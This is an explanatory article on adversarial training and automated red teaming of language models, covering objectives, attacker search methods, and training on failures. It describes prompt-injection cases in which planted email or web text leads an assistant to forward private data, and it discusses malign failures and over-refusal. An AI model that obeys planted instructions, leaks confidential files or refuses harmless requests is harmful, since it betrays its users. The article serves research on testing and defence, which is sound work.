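# Adversarial training of AI systems on wide input ranges, and the limits of its coverage

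## What is adversarial training, and what is it meant to fix?

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning systems more reliable. An attacker searches for inputs that make the system, called the target model, behave badly. The developers then train the model to behave well on these inputs, which are called failing inputs. The attacker may be a person or a program, need not intend harm, and often works for the developer.

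Researchers at Google made the method practical for image classifiers in 2014, and AI companies now apply it to commercial language models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* describes one such effort from July 2026. The company trained one model to attack its others and used the attacks in training GPT-5.6. The attacks were prompt injections, which are inputs containing instructions that the model should not follow. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had six times fewer failures on a benchmark of direct prompt injections than GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model four months earlier.

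### Why good average behaviour is not enough

Ordinary training reduces a system's average error over a large set of examples. A failure that occurs on one input in a million barely changes that average, so training does little to remove it. This hardly matters for a spam filter, but it matters a great deal where one failure could be ruinous. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) give two reasons why training can leave such failures in place. The failing input may be unlike the training data, because the world has changed or somebody is deliberately feeding the system strange inputs. Or it may be a normal kind of input that is so rare that none appeared in training.

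*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) shows how much testing it can take to find rare failures. One example is a carmaker for whom a single accident caused by its self-driving car outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company would have to test-drive the car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it is safe enough to sell. In the paper's simulations, a humanoid trained for 300,000 episodes to stand without falling still fell about once in every 110,000 episodes. At that rate, an evaluation as long as the training run would produce about three falls, and one of a few thousand episodes would probably produce none. Uesato and colleagues trained a program to predict risky starting positions from the falls of earlier, clumsier versions of the humanoid. Using its predictions, they needed a median of 33 episodes to find a fall.

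The same arithmetic applies to language models on a larger scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that safety evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A failure that occurs once in a million queries will most likely not appear in a test of a thousand, but it will occur about a thousand times a day at a billion daily queries.

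### The task in formal terms

Ziegler and colleagues state the task as follows. A system $\pi$ takes an input $x$ and produces an output $y$, possibly with some randomness. A test $c(x,y)$ comes out true if giving output $y$ to input $x$ would be a catastrophe. A separate score $r(x,y)$ measures how well the system does its normal job, and its average over the normal input distribution (the range of inputs the system meets, with how often each occurs) gives the measure of ordinary performance:

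$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X}\,[\,r(x, \pi(x))\,]$$

Adversarial training should turn $\pi$ into a modified system that causes far fewer catastrophes, on familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike, while $R$ hardly drops.

The judge is the person or system that carries out the test $c$. Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used human contractors as judges in their experiment and defined a catastrophe as a story continuation in which a character was injured. The setting assumes that the judge can safely assess any example during training but is too slow or too expensive to check every output once the system is in use. If developers could run $c$ on every output, they could block the bad ones and the problem would disappear.

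Ziegler and colleagues keep the two measures separate instead of combining them by giving catastrophes an enormous negative score. They do this so that standard methods can keep improving $r$ while the search for rare failures uses a simpler yes-or-no question. Tracking $R$ also rules out the trivial solution of a system that avoids catastrophes by refusing every request, which would be useless.

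### The worst case as a training objective

The mathematics of adversarial training comes from image classification. An adversarial example, in the original sense, is an image with a small, deliberate alteration that makes a classifier mislabel it, often with high confidence, although a person may see no difference. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, likened such classifiers to a Potemkin village: convincing on natural images, and a façade at points that natural images rarely reach. They also found a quick way to produce the alterations. For each pixel, one calculates whether making it lighter or darker would increase the classifier's error, and then shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction:

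$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's adjustable parameters, $L$ for its error (the "loss"), and $y$ for the correct label. In the previous section, $y$ stood for an output.

The calculation took little compute, so Goodfellow and colleagues could repeat it throughout training against the current version of the classifier. They gave clean and altered images equal weight. On handwritten digits, the error rate on altered images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained classifiers on images with two types of random noise of the same size. These classifiers still got 86.2% and 90.4% of the adversarially altered images wrong, so nearly all the benefit came from searching for the harmful direction.

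Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the procedure into an explicit objective. Standard training looks for parameters that make the average loss small:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\,\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

Their version puts an attacker inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\,\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

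In the min-max objective, an attacker searches a set $S$ of permitted alterations for the $\delta$ that most increases the loss on each image $x$. Training then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the altered image. In practice, each training step runs the attack, replaces the original image with the altered one, and updates $\theta$ as usual.

The formula is attractive because it comes with a guarantee. If the loss on an image stays small for every $\delta$ in $S$, no permitted alteration of that image can fool the classifier, including alterations nobody has thought of. The guarantee does not cover alterations outside $S$. It also depends on the attacker finding the maximum loss, and the search Mądry and colleagues used, which climbs towards higher loss in small steps, can get stuck on a local peak. They checked this by restarting the climb from 100,000 random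 points around each of several images. The peaks were all about equally high, which is encouraging but cannot exclude an isolated higher one. Their best classifiers labelled more than 89% of handwritten digits correctly under the strongest attacks they tried, and 46% of images in CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

That was a large advance in 2017, but it did not solve even this restricted problem. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes resistance to small perturbations as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved. Two of its authors have spent years breaking proposed defences.

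### From small alterations to any input at all

A safe system has to withstand more than small alterations to its inputs. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) observed that training a classifier against an attacker who can slightly change every pixel does not protect it from one who slightly rotates the image. They proposed a contest in which the attacker could submit any image that a panel of human judges unanimously labelled a bird or a bicycle. The defending model could decline to answer if it was unsure, but a single confident mistake would break the defence. The first model to survive 90 days would win a large prize. An unrestricted adversarial example is an input that makes a model fail, whether or not it resembles a normal input.

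Dropping the restriction to $S$ removes both the bound on the search and the source of correct labels. A picture of a cat with imperceptible changes is still a picture of a cat, so an attacker confined to $S$ could copy the label from the original. Once the attacker may submit anything, somebody has to look at each input and decide what the correct behaviour would have been. This is why the contest has a human panel and the setting of Ziegler and colleagues has a judge.

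With language models there is no natural way to put the boundary back. In image classification, Rando and colleagues explain, the correct answer depends on the input. Swapping a cat for a dog and getting the answer "dog" is no attack, so it makes sense to ask that the attacker leave the picture looking the same. A rule such as "never help build a weapon" holds whatever the user typed, and there is no original text for the attacker to stay close to. The worst case therefore ranges over all possible inputs. In the notation of the catastrophe test, the objective becomes

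$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{x}\; \Pr\big[\,c(x, \pi_\theta(x)) = 1\,\big]$$

with $x$ free to be any input and with the side condition that $R$ stays high.

No one can compute that maximum by trying every input, because the number of possible attacks grows exponentially with the length of the text. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists this as one of several difficulties. For a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are roughly $10^{94}$ different messages just twenty fragments long. Text also comes in discrete units, so an attacker cannot adjust it smoothly towards a worse input, as they can with pixels. The min-max formula describes what developers would like to achieve, but in practice they search only a very small part of the space. Coverage is the share of the possible failures, or of the inputs that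 matter, that this search reaches.

### One round of the loop

Suppose a law firm gives its staff an assistant that reads and writes email. The assistant handles confidential files properly except when three things coincide: the user is replying to somebody outside the firm, the thread contains a message forwarded by a colleague, and the user asks for "everything relevant" as an attachment. Then it attaches a confidential settlement file. If each of these features occurs in one request in a hundred, independently of the others, all three occur together in one request in a million. A test on a thousand random requests has about one chance in a thousand of including this combination.

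The attacker suspects that outside recipients are a weak spot, so instead of drawing requests at random, it keeps that feature fixed and varies everything else. After some hundreds of attempts, the assistant sends out the settlement file. A judge then reads the request and the reply and decides whether this was a catastrophe. The function $c$ takes both $x$ and $y$ because the reply alone is not always enough to decide. If the user had named the file and asked the assistant to send it to the other side's lawyers, the same attachment would have been correct.

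The developers then train the assistant on the failing request, paired with a better response, perhaps one that asks the user to confirm the file first. They mix in harmless requests for attachments, because an assistant that learned never to attach anything would satisfy the judge but frustrate users. Refusing harmless requests as a side effect of safety training is called over-refusal. The attacker then starts again on the updated assistant. The old request no longer works, so the attacker tries other routes and might find that the file still leaks through a calendar invitation. The developers train on that too. The rounds continue until the attacker runs out of budget or stops finding failures.

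The usefulness of a round of adversarial training depends on what the assistant learned from it. The assistant may have learned a general habit of checking before confidential material leaves the firm, or it may have learned only to react to the words "everything relevant". Either would produce the same behavior on the request that the developers trained on.

Real assistants can fail in a similar way. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini in a scenario where an outsider sends the user an email containing planted instructions. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the model reads the planted text along with everything else and may forward the user's private emails to the outsider. A program judged whether each attack succeeded by checking whether the model had issued the command that sends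 the private data out. A real outsider would not know what the inbox contained, so the attacker in the study refined its planted text on made-up secrets and conversations, hoping that it would work on others. Adversarial training made Gemini harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities. Shi and colleagues still decline to call the model truly robust, because nobody can enumerate all possible attacks.

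OpenAI has gone through the same cycle with the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser. OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections, and the company responded with a newly adversarially trained model and stronger safeguards around it.

### Robust training, and which failures matter most

Google DeepMind's plan for the safety of very capable AI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), treats adversarial training as part of robust training, which means training a system on a wider distribution of inputs so that it does not behave badly outside the original one. Other parts of the plan are supposed to provide a reliable way of telling good behaviour from bad, and robust training addresses where to apply it. Developers find or construct new inputs, preferring informative and potentially dangerous ones, and train the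 model to behave well on them. An AI judge helps to select the inputs most worth training on, and it scores the model's behaviour on the new inputs or passes hard cases to a stronger overseer. The plan also includes active learning, which favours inputs on which the model is uncertain, and continued training after release.

Shah and colleagues are unsure whether adversarial search can "bottom out" in a robust model or only repairs one kind of weakness that happens to be easy to find.

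The doubt matters less if adversarial training has to remove only some failures. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI and a co-author of the bird-or-bicycle proposal, argued in 2018 for narrowing the goal in this way. He called a failure benign when a system performs poorly because it meets a situation it cannot handle. It may then behave erratically or in a way that serves an outside attacker, as a security hole does. In a malign failure, the system still works competently, but towards an unintended goal. The email assistant could send a file outside the firm through either kind of failure, and the judge would mark both as catastrophes. The failure is benign if the assistant mistakes an outside address for a colleague's. It is malign if the assistant correctly identifies the recipient and the file but sends the file anyway, in pursuit of an aim the firm never gave it.

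Shah and colleagues similarly distinguish mistakes, where the system does not know that its output will cause harm, from misalignment, where it does. They expect ordinary safety engineering, including testing, to handle most mistakes, and their plan focuses on misalignment and deliberate misuse by people.

Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to remove every benign failure, but he was more hopeful about malign ones because of how training produces ability. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters step by step, makes a part of the network competent only through what that part does on the training data. A part that does nothing there cannot become intelligent. Since a malign failure requires intelligence, the machinery behind it must already be running during training, where it produces acceptable behaviour, and must turn harmful only under different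 conditions. Investigators can therefore examine what the network does on data they already have and ask under what conditions the same machinery would do harm, without studying the network's response to every conceivable input. Once they understand those conditions, they can write inputs that meet them and train on those.

Modern models can cope well with inputs unlike anything in their training data, and this is consistent with the argument. The claim is only that any sophisticated machinery in the model must have been active in training, and a model that generalises well is applying that same machinery to new inputs. A more serious limitation is that the argument depends on being able to look inside a network and understand what is there, so it is less useful to an attacker who can only type in requests and read the replies.

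Christiano conceded that the boundary between the two kinds of failure is less clear than the definitions suggest. Suppose a system estimates what a person wants and then searches all possible strategies for the one that best fits the estimate. A slight error in the estimate is an honest mistake, but the search turns it into competent pursuit of the wrong thing. Christiano hoped that corrigible systems, which accept correction and keep people in control, would make the boundary sharper, but called this highly speculative. Ziegler and colleagues expect accidental mistakes to become rarer as AI systems grow more capable, and deliberate misbehaviour to become the greater worry.

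## How is a wide range of inputs searched for misbehaviour?

The attacker in the email example started from a hunch about outside recipients. Hunches can't cover every situation an assistant might encounter, so researchers have automated the search, a practice called automated red teaming.

In an automated search, a generator produces inputs, the target model responds, a judge scores how badly it behaved, and a selection rule decides which inputs to keep and what the generator should try next. The selection rule has a large effect on coverage. A search that favours severity alone finds one bad failure and keeps repeating it, while one that favours variety alone produces thousands of different inputs that the target handles well.

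### One language model writes tests for another

In early efforts, people wrote the test inputs, which limited their number and variety. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write them instead. They searched for offensive replies from a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters. The model wrote questions, the chatbot answered them, and a classifier trained to recognise offensive language checked the answers.

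In the simplest version, the question-writing model received only the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and continued the list. It produced half a million different questions this way, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew offensive replies.

Showing the question-writing model earlier questions that had worked raised its success rate, as did training it on them. Reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a high score, raised the rate most. With the classifier's score as the reward, more than 40% of the model's questions drew an offensive reply, over ten times the initial rate. But 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the chatbot answered badly when asked what it would do if it were invisible. Most of the increase came from repeating this one kind of question. A developer who trained the chatbot on the model's questions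 would mainly teach it to handle questions about invisibility.

A gentler form of reinforcement learning produced questions about as varied and difficult as those of paid human testers, but the people and the models still seemed to find different problems. The human testers' questions were themselves offensive 36% of the time, compared with at most 19% for the reinforcement-learning methods and 2.3% for the simplest method. Perez and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of testing complement each other.

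They also pointed out that a language model picks up biases from its training text, so it may rarely write questions about some topics or groups of people. The classifier has biases too, and if it does not recognise a certain kind of offensive reply, those failures go uncounted, however many questions produce them. Lowering the classifier's threshold catches more of these cases but also produces more false positives.

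### Why a search rewarded only for success narrows

The narrowing follows from the objective. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the attacker produces input $x$, and let $R(x)$ be the average score that the judge gives to the target's responses to it. Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacker to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[R(x)] = \sum_x p(x)\,R(x)$$

This is a weighted average, so it is largest when all the weight is on the highest-scoring input. If an attacker has found one input that scores 0.95 and a thousand unrelated ones that score 0.90, it maximises the objective by always producing the first, although developers would learn far more from the other thousand.

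Developers usually restrain the attacker with a penalty for drifting away from the language model it started as, $p_{\text{ref}}$. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) give the best possible attacker under this penalty:

$$p^{*}(x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x)/\beta\big)$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If two inputs were equally likely at the start and score 0.95 and 0.85, an attacker trained with $\beta = 0.1$ produces the first about 2.7 times as often as the second. With $\beta = 0.01$, it produces the first about 22,000 times as often. Weakening the penalty therefore makes the attacker more successful but its inputs less varied, as Perez and colleagues saw in their experiments. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) instead trains the attacker to produce each input with a probability proportional to its score. An input that scores 0.90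 then appears almost as often as one that scores 0.95.

Chris Tava of Microsoft measured the narrowing over time in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026). Tava trained an attacker on success alone and regularly retrained the target on the attacks that got through. Tava measured variety as the average distance between attacks aimed at the same harmful behaviour, relative to that distance before training. After 24 updates of the attacker, variety had fallen to 61–63% of its starting level in all three runs, while attacks kept becoming more successful. In two of the runs, variety first rose well above its starting level, so a shorter experiment could have suggested that this training increases variety.

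*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tested whether attacks narrow because retraining the target closes off all but a few kinds. It repeated the experiment with a target that never changed, and the attacks narrowed sooner. After twelve updates, their variety was at 50% of its starting level, compared with 89% when the target kept learning. Attacks that resembled earlier successes also worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures, so rewarding success keeps steering the attacker back towards what has already worked. Each condition was run only once, so chance may explain some of the difference in timing.

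### Keeping an archive of different failures

One way to search a wide range of inputs is to keep the most effective input found of each kind. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid with ten topics, such as fraud or self-harm, along one side and ten styles of attack, such as role play or misspelling, along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective input found so far for that combination of topic and style.

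At each step, the program picks a random input from the grid and chooses a different cell as its destination, favouring cells whose current input is weak. A language model rewrites the input to fit that cell's topic and style. If the result is too similar to the original, the program discards it. Otherwise the target responds to it, and a judge compares that response with the target's response to the input already in the cell. The program keeps whichever input drew the more harmful response. A very effective fraud attack can therefore replace another fraud attack of the same style, but not the attacks in other cells.

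The judge compares two responses instead of scoring each one. Language models agree with people more often when the models compare responses than when they score them. Scores also have a maximum, and once an input reaches it, a better input can't score higher.

After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the inputs in the grid succeeded against small versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and 98% succeeded against two other open models. Moving inputs between cells contributed to these rates, since an attack that works for one topic is often a good starting point for another. The search did worse when it wrote every input from scratch or reworked inputs only within their own cell.

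A grid does not guarantee variety by itself, because one text can fit several cells with little change. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the similarity check, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the search began to fill different cells with nearly the same text, and a measure of overlapping wording among the inputs rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

A full grid can also make coverage look more complete than it is. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 on inputs from twelve of their grids and tested it on inputs from three others. The success rate of these attacks fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they reran the whole search, which adapted its attacks to the trained model, 39% of the inputs in the new grid succeeded.

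The choice of topics and styles also limits the search, since the grid has no cell for a failure that fits none of them. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the fixed grid with groups of inputs that have similar text. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) keeps an archive but uses it to map whole regions where a model fails, so that researchers can compare the maps of different models.

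### Rewarding the attacker for novelty

A second remedy keeps reinforcement learning and changes the reward. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) separates choosing an attack's goal from working out how to achieve it. A language model first writes a long list of goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for the judge. The researchers then train an attacker to achieve whichever goal it is given, and having thousands of different goals gives it less opportunity to repeat itself.

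The attacker can still use the same trick for every goal. The researchers noticed, for instance, that it asked for a satirical newspaper column in attacks on quite different subjects. They therefore gave it several attempts in a row at each goal and rewarded it for making each attempt different from the previous ones.

To measure the difference, they turned each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content of a text, and removed the part that reflected the goal. What remained, $\phi_{\text{style}}$, mostly captured the style or tactic. The novelty reward for attempt $p_T$ is

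$$R_{\text{div}} = 1 - \max_{t<T}\,\mathrm{sim}\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(p_t),\,\phi_{\text{style}}(p_T)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how alike two embeddings are. Because of the maximum, a close resemblance to any single earlier attempt is enough to lose the reward. The researchers multiplied novelty by success, so an attack had to do reasonably well on both. They also penalised length, after finding that the attacker could make its attempts look different by padding them with arbitrary text.

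The following results come from attacks on GPT-4 Turbo by models about the size of GPT-3.5. Higher variety scores mean the attacks differ more from one another.

| Method | Success rate | Variety overall | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting an untrained attacker | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning for success alone | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| An earlier novelty reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
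| Several attempts with a reward for new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The new method succeeded somewhat less often, but its attacks were much more varied. However, the success rates in the table come from OpenAI's general classifier for harmful content and don't measure whether the attacker achieved its assigned goal. By that standard, the methods with several attempts succeeded only 3% of the time, because the attacker had mostly learned to elicit something harmful regardless of the goal.

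Numerical measures of variety can also be misleading. The attacks from the earlier novelty reward scored fairly well on variety, but the researchers who read them found them much alike. Beutel and colleagues also warn that an attacker can earn its reward by finding weaknesses in the judge instead of the target. When Samvelyan and colleagues searched for inputs that elicit help with cyberattacks, their automatic judge counted every input in the final grids as a success, but human experts accepted between 80% and 94%, depending on the target.

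### Searches in 2025 and 2026

*PIPETTE* (2026) reports that attackers can satisfy a simple novelty reward by rewording a handful of strategies, after which their coverage of new attacks stops growing. Its method instead keeps a dictionary of the strategies found so far and gives a successful attack a larger reward when the dictionary covers less of its strategy. The method rebuilds the dictionary during the search, because otherwise the attacker could find one strategy outside it and collect the same reward indefinitely.

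Yun and colleagues change the target instead. They found that even attackers designed to sample many kinds of failure converge on the easy ones, such as questions about finding somebody's home address. They periodically train the target to refuse the attacks found so far, and reset the attacker to its original state. The old attacks then earn no reward, so the attacker has to find different ones. Joint training of an attacker and a defender works in a similar way to make the model more robust, but the main purpose here is to move the search into new areas.

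Yun and colleagues compared this with the older sampling method by testing each attacker against a model trained on the attacks the other had found. Their attacker succeeded 31.28% of the time, and the older one 0.07%. The extra work added only 6% to the computation. Resetting the attacker may matter as much as retraining the target, because Tava's attackers also faced a target that kept learning, but they were not reset and still narrowed to a smaller range of attacks.

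An attacker can reuse known tactics instead of inventing its own. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts from a public collection of about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 tactics. Combining one request with two tactics gives more than 8 trillion possibilities. A small program learns from each result which kinds of combination tend to work, and keeps trying some it is uncertain about. In 10,000 attempts against a Llama 3 model, the version that most favoured success succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 9% for random combinations. This kind of search can cover known tactics systematically, but it relies on other people to discover new ones.

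Rewarding variety also has drawbacks. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker that gets a higher reward when its attacks differ from a reference set. The attacker became slightly less successful on the kinds of task it had trained on and more successful on others. With some settings, the extra reward made training collapse, and the researchers could not explain why.

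Random sampling is a useful check on all these methods because it doesn't tend to return to earlier successes. A directed search can find more failures than random sampling while missing more kinds of them. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) sorts failures into groups and counts how many groups each method reaches. A search designed for variety found substantially more failures than random sampling, but both reached 78% of the groups on average. On one of the five systems tested, that search reached only 50% of the groups, while random sampling reached 65%.

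### Searching over categories of queries

Even a varied collection of attacks may contain little that an ordinary user would type. This matters more to a developer who wants to know what will go wrong in everyday use than to one worried about determined attackers. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding ordinary kinds of query that lead a model to break its developer's principles, such as a rule against encouraging crime.

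A fixed set of test questions is too small to reveal rare violations. A search that optimises the wording of individual prompts can reveal them, but it tends to find text so specific that nobody else will write it. Rahn and colleagues therefore search over descriptions of queries, which they call categories. One example is "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." Many different questions can fit one category. If many of them lead to bad responses, the exact wording is not the cause, and other users who ask this type of question are likely to see the same behaviour.

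Suppose one query in 100,000 belongs to a certain category, and the model breaks a principle in 30% of its responses to such queries. Ten million queries will include about 100 from the category and produce about 30 violations. A test of 10,000 randomly chosen queries would have about a 3% chance of catching a violation. Once a search has identified the category, sixteen queries from it should produce about five violations.

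The search uses four specially trained models:

- **The category generator** proposes categories that resemble real use. To train it, the researchers collected 1.4 million queries, mostly from public records of people's conversations with chatbots. Claude 3.7 Sonnet described each query in ten short statements about its topic, tone, format and so on, and combinations of these statements served as example categories.
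- **The query generator** learned from the same data to do the reverse. It receives a category and writes a realistic query that fits it.
- **The reward model** scores how badly a response violates a given principle. It learned from pairs of queries and responses for which another language model had picked the worse violation. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each of twelve principles, which they took from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models.
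- **The filter** scores how innocent a query is. A model that produces insults when a user demands insults is a less surprising discovery than one that produces them unprompted.

The filter changes the reward as follows:

$$r_{f,\tau}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } f(x)\ge\tau\\ r_{\min} & \text{if } f(x)<\tau \end{cases}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to query $x$, and $f(x)$ is the filter's score for the query. If $f(x)$ is below the threshold $\tau$, the query receives the lowest reward, $r_{\min}$, however bad the response. Raising the threshold restricts the search to more innocent queries. The researchers score a category by averaging the rewards of sixteen queries drawn from it.

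### The two search algorithms

Category-Level RL uses reinforcement learning to improve the category generator. Each round has four steps:

1. The category generator proposes sixteen categories, arranged in pairs.
2. The query generator writes sixteen queries for each category, and the target model answers them.
3. The reward model scores the answers, and each category receives the highest score among its sixteen.
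4. Training makes the category generator more likely to propose the better category of each pair and less likely to propose the worse one.

The third step uses the highest score because, although the researchers wanted categories with a high average, training on the highest score led to better averages than training on the average itself. Each round takes 256 queries, so the budget of 102,400 queries allows 400 rounds. The query generator does not change during the search, which keeps the queries realistic because the attacker cannot learn to write the strange strings that prompt optimisation often produces.

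Query-Category Iteration leaves all the models as they are and improves a small pool of examples instead:

1. The algorithm draws 240 random categories and one query from each. It keeps the five queries whose responses score highest.
2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reads these five queries with their responses and lists five attributes that the queries have in common. Together, the attributes form the current category.
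3. The algorithm makes 200 looser or equal versions of this category by keeping between one and five of its attributes, and adds 40 random categories. It then tries one query from each.
4. The best five queries seen so far form the new pool, and the process returns to the second step.

Dropping attributes shows which ones matter. If queries without an attribute still score well, they enter the pool, and the next description is likely to leave that attribute out. The random categories give the search a chance to find something unrelated. The search still tends to settle quickly on whatever its first sample contained, so the researchers ran fifteen separate searches at once and took the best category from all of them.

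### What the category search found

For comparison, Rahn and colleagues also spent the full budget on random categories. They ran all three methods on Llama 3.1 8B for the twelve principles and on three other models for fewer principles. The table gives the average score of the best category found for Llama. The scores have no natural unit and can be compared only within a row.

| Principle violated | Random categories | Category-Level RL | Query-Category Iteration |
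|---|---|---|---|
| No threats to humanity or support for AI supremacy | 2.87 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| No support for illegal activity | −2.25 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| No racism | −2.25 | 7.12 | 6.00 |
| No religious discrimination | −0.90 | 4.84 | 5.32 |

Both algorithms beat random categories in every comparison. Category-Level RL ended with the higher score for eleven of the twelve principles on Llama, while Query-Category Iteration reached good scores with fewer queries.

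These comparisons did not use the filter, so the winning categories include some in which the user plainly asks for bad behaviour. For example, when Category-Level RL searched for cases where GPT-4.1 Mini violated the principle against abusing the user, its best category had more than ten attributes, including explicit instructions to be rude and aggressive. The search had narrowed again, this time because the algorithm kept adding attributes as the reward rose, which made the queries more alike. Query-Category Iteration can use only five attributes, so its categories usually stay broader.

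With the filter on, the searches found failures on much more ordinary requests. The researchers tested seven models in all, including three versions of Claude. When users asked Llama 3.1 8B in Chinese for a detailed timeline of future technology, it often predicted that AI would rule or eliminate humanity. When asked for lists of prison survival items, GPT-4.1 Mini recommended improvised weapons. When asked in Chinese for a casual essay about the Spring Festival, Claude Sonnet 4 often wrote as though it had grown up in China, which violates a principle against implying that it has a life history. This last case is debatable, since a person who asks for such an essay may well want it in the first person.

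The researchers measured how often the failure occurred for a few categories of query. In one category, the queries asked in Russian for a set number of drawbacks of Paris, based on tourists' complaints. Claude 3.5 Haiku presented migrants as a problem in 29% of its responses. The rate fell when the researchers changed the language, the city, the people complaining or the way of specifying the number of points. The full effect required the whole combination, so a tester who tried each feature separately could have missed it. Rahn and colleagues suspect that such combinations arise because developers train models on several unrelated datasets, from which the models learn accidental links between, for example, a language or format and a type of content.

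The 30% in the earlier example is therefore realistic for at least one category. The category's share of traffic, the other number in the example, is harder to know because the generators imitate public chat records, which may differ from the queries a particular product receives. The generators also learned only from the first message of each conversation. Failures that develop over a long exchange or during tool use need a different kind of search, such as using auditor agents to set up whole situations and converse with the target. A list of bad categories also gives no estimate of how often the failures missing from it will occur. Jones and colleagues approach this problem through forecasting.

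Rahn and colleagues suggest that developers could use the categories to revise a model's written principles or to produce training examples with the query generator. They leave both to future work, so their results show that the method finds failures, but not whether training on those failures would remove them.

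## How is a model trained on the failures that the search finds?

A search produces inputs on which the model failed. Before training on them, developers have to decide what the model should have done instead, how to teach it to do that, how much ordinary data to mix in, and when to search again.

### Showing the right response or rewarding it

In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair each failing input $x$ with a good response $y^{*}$ and train the model to make that response more probable:

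$$\min_{\theta}\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^{*})}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^{*}\mid x)\big]$$

Training on these failures requires good responses, which Shi and colleagues generated automatically for Gemini 2.5. They took inputs on which the model had followed planted instructions, added a warning against exposing private information, and ran the model again. They kept a response only if it ignored the planted instructions and still did what the user had asked. Training on these responses teaches the model to behave the same way without the warning. The responses are also close to what the model would normally write, so training on them is less likely to damage its other abilities.

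Reinforcement learning needs no written response, only a score for each attempt. For an agent that may meet planted instructions, *PIPETTE* describes a simple reward:

$$r = u\,(1-a)$$

Here $u$ is 1 if the agent completes the user's task, and $a$ is 1 if it carries out the planted task. The agent earns the reward only if it completes the user's task without carrying out the planted one.

*PIPETTE* compares the two methods on two small models. The researchers used two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to collect successful attacks on the models, then trained the models on each program's collection with both methods. The table shows how many of 97 clean tasks the agents then completed, and how often the most successful of three unfamiliar attacks hijacked them on 40 other tasks.

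| Model and source of attacks | Clean tasks completed before training | After reinforcement learning: completed / hijacked | After supervised training: completed / hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 61.9% | 54.6% / 27.5% | 49.5% / 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 61.9% | 60.8% / 47.5% | 53.6% / 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RL-Hammer | 40.2% | 29.9% / 25.0% | 15.5% / 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISmith | 40.2% | 25.8% / 27.5% | 16.5% / 20.0% |

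Supervised training made the agents harder to hijack, but they also got less done. *PIPETTE* suggests that this happened because a recorded response shows one good way through a task and gives no feedback when the model departs from it. The model can therefore drift towards stopping whenever a document contains something that reads like an instruction. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts, so it gets no reward if it stops early. But the score is crude, since an agent that ignores the planted instruction and then gives up receives the same zero as one that obeys it.

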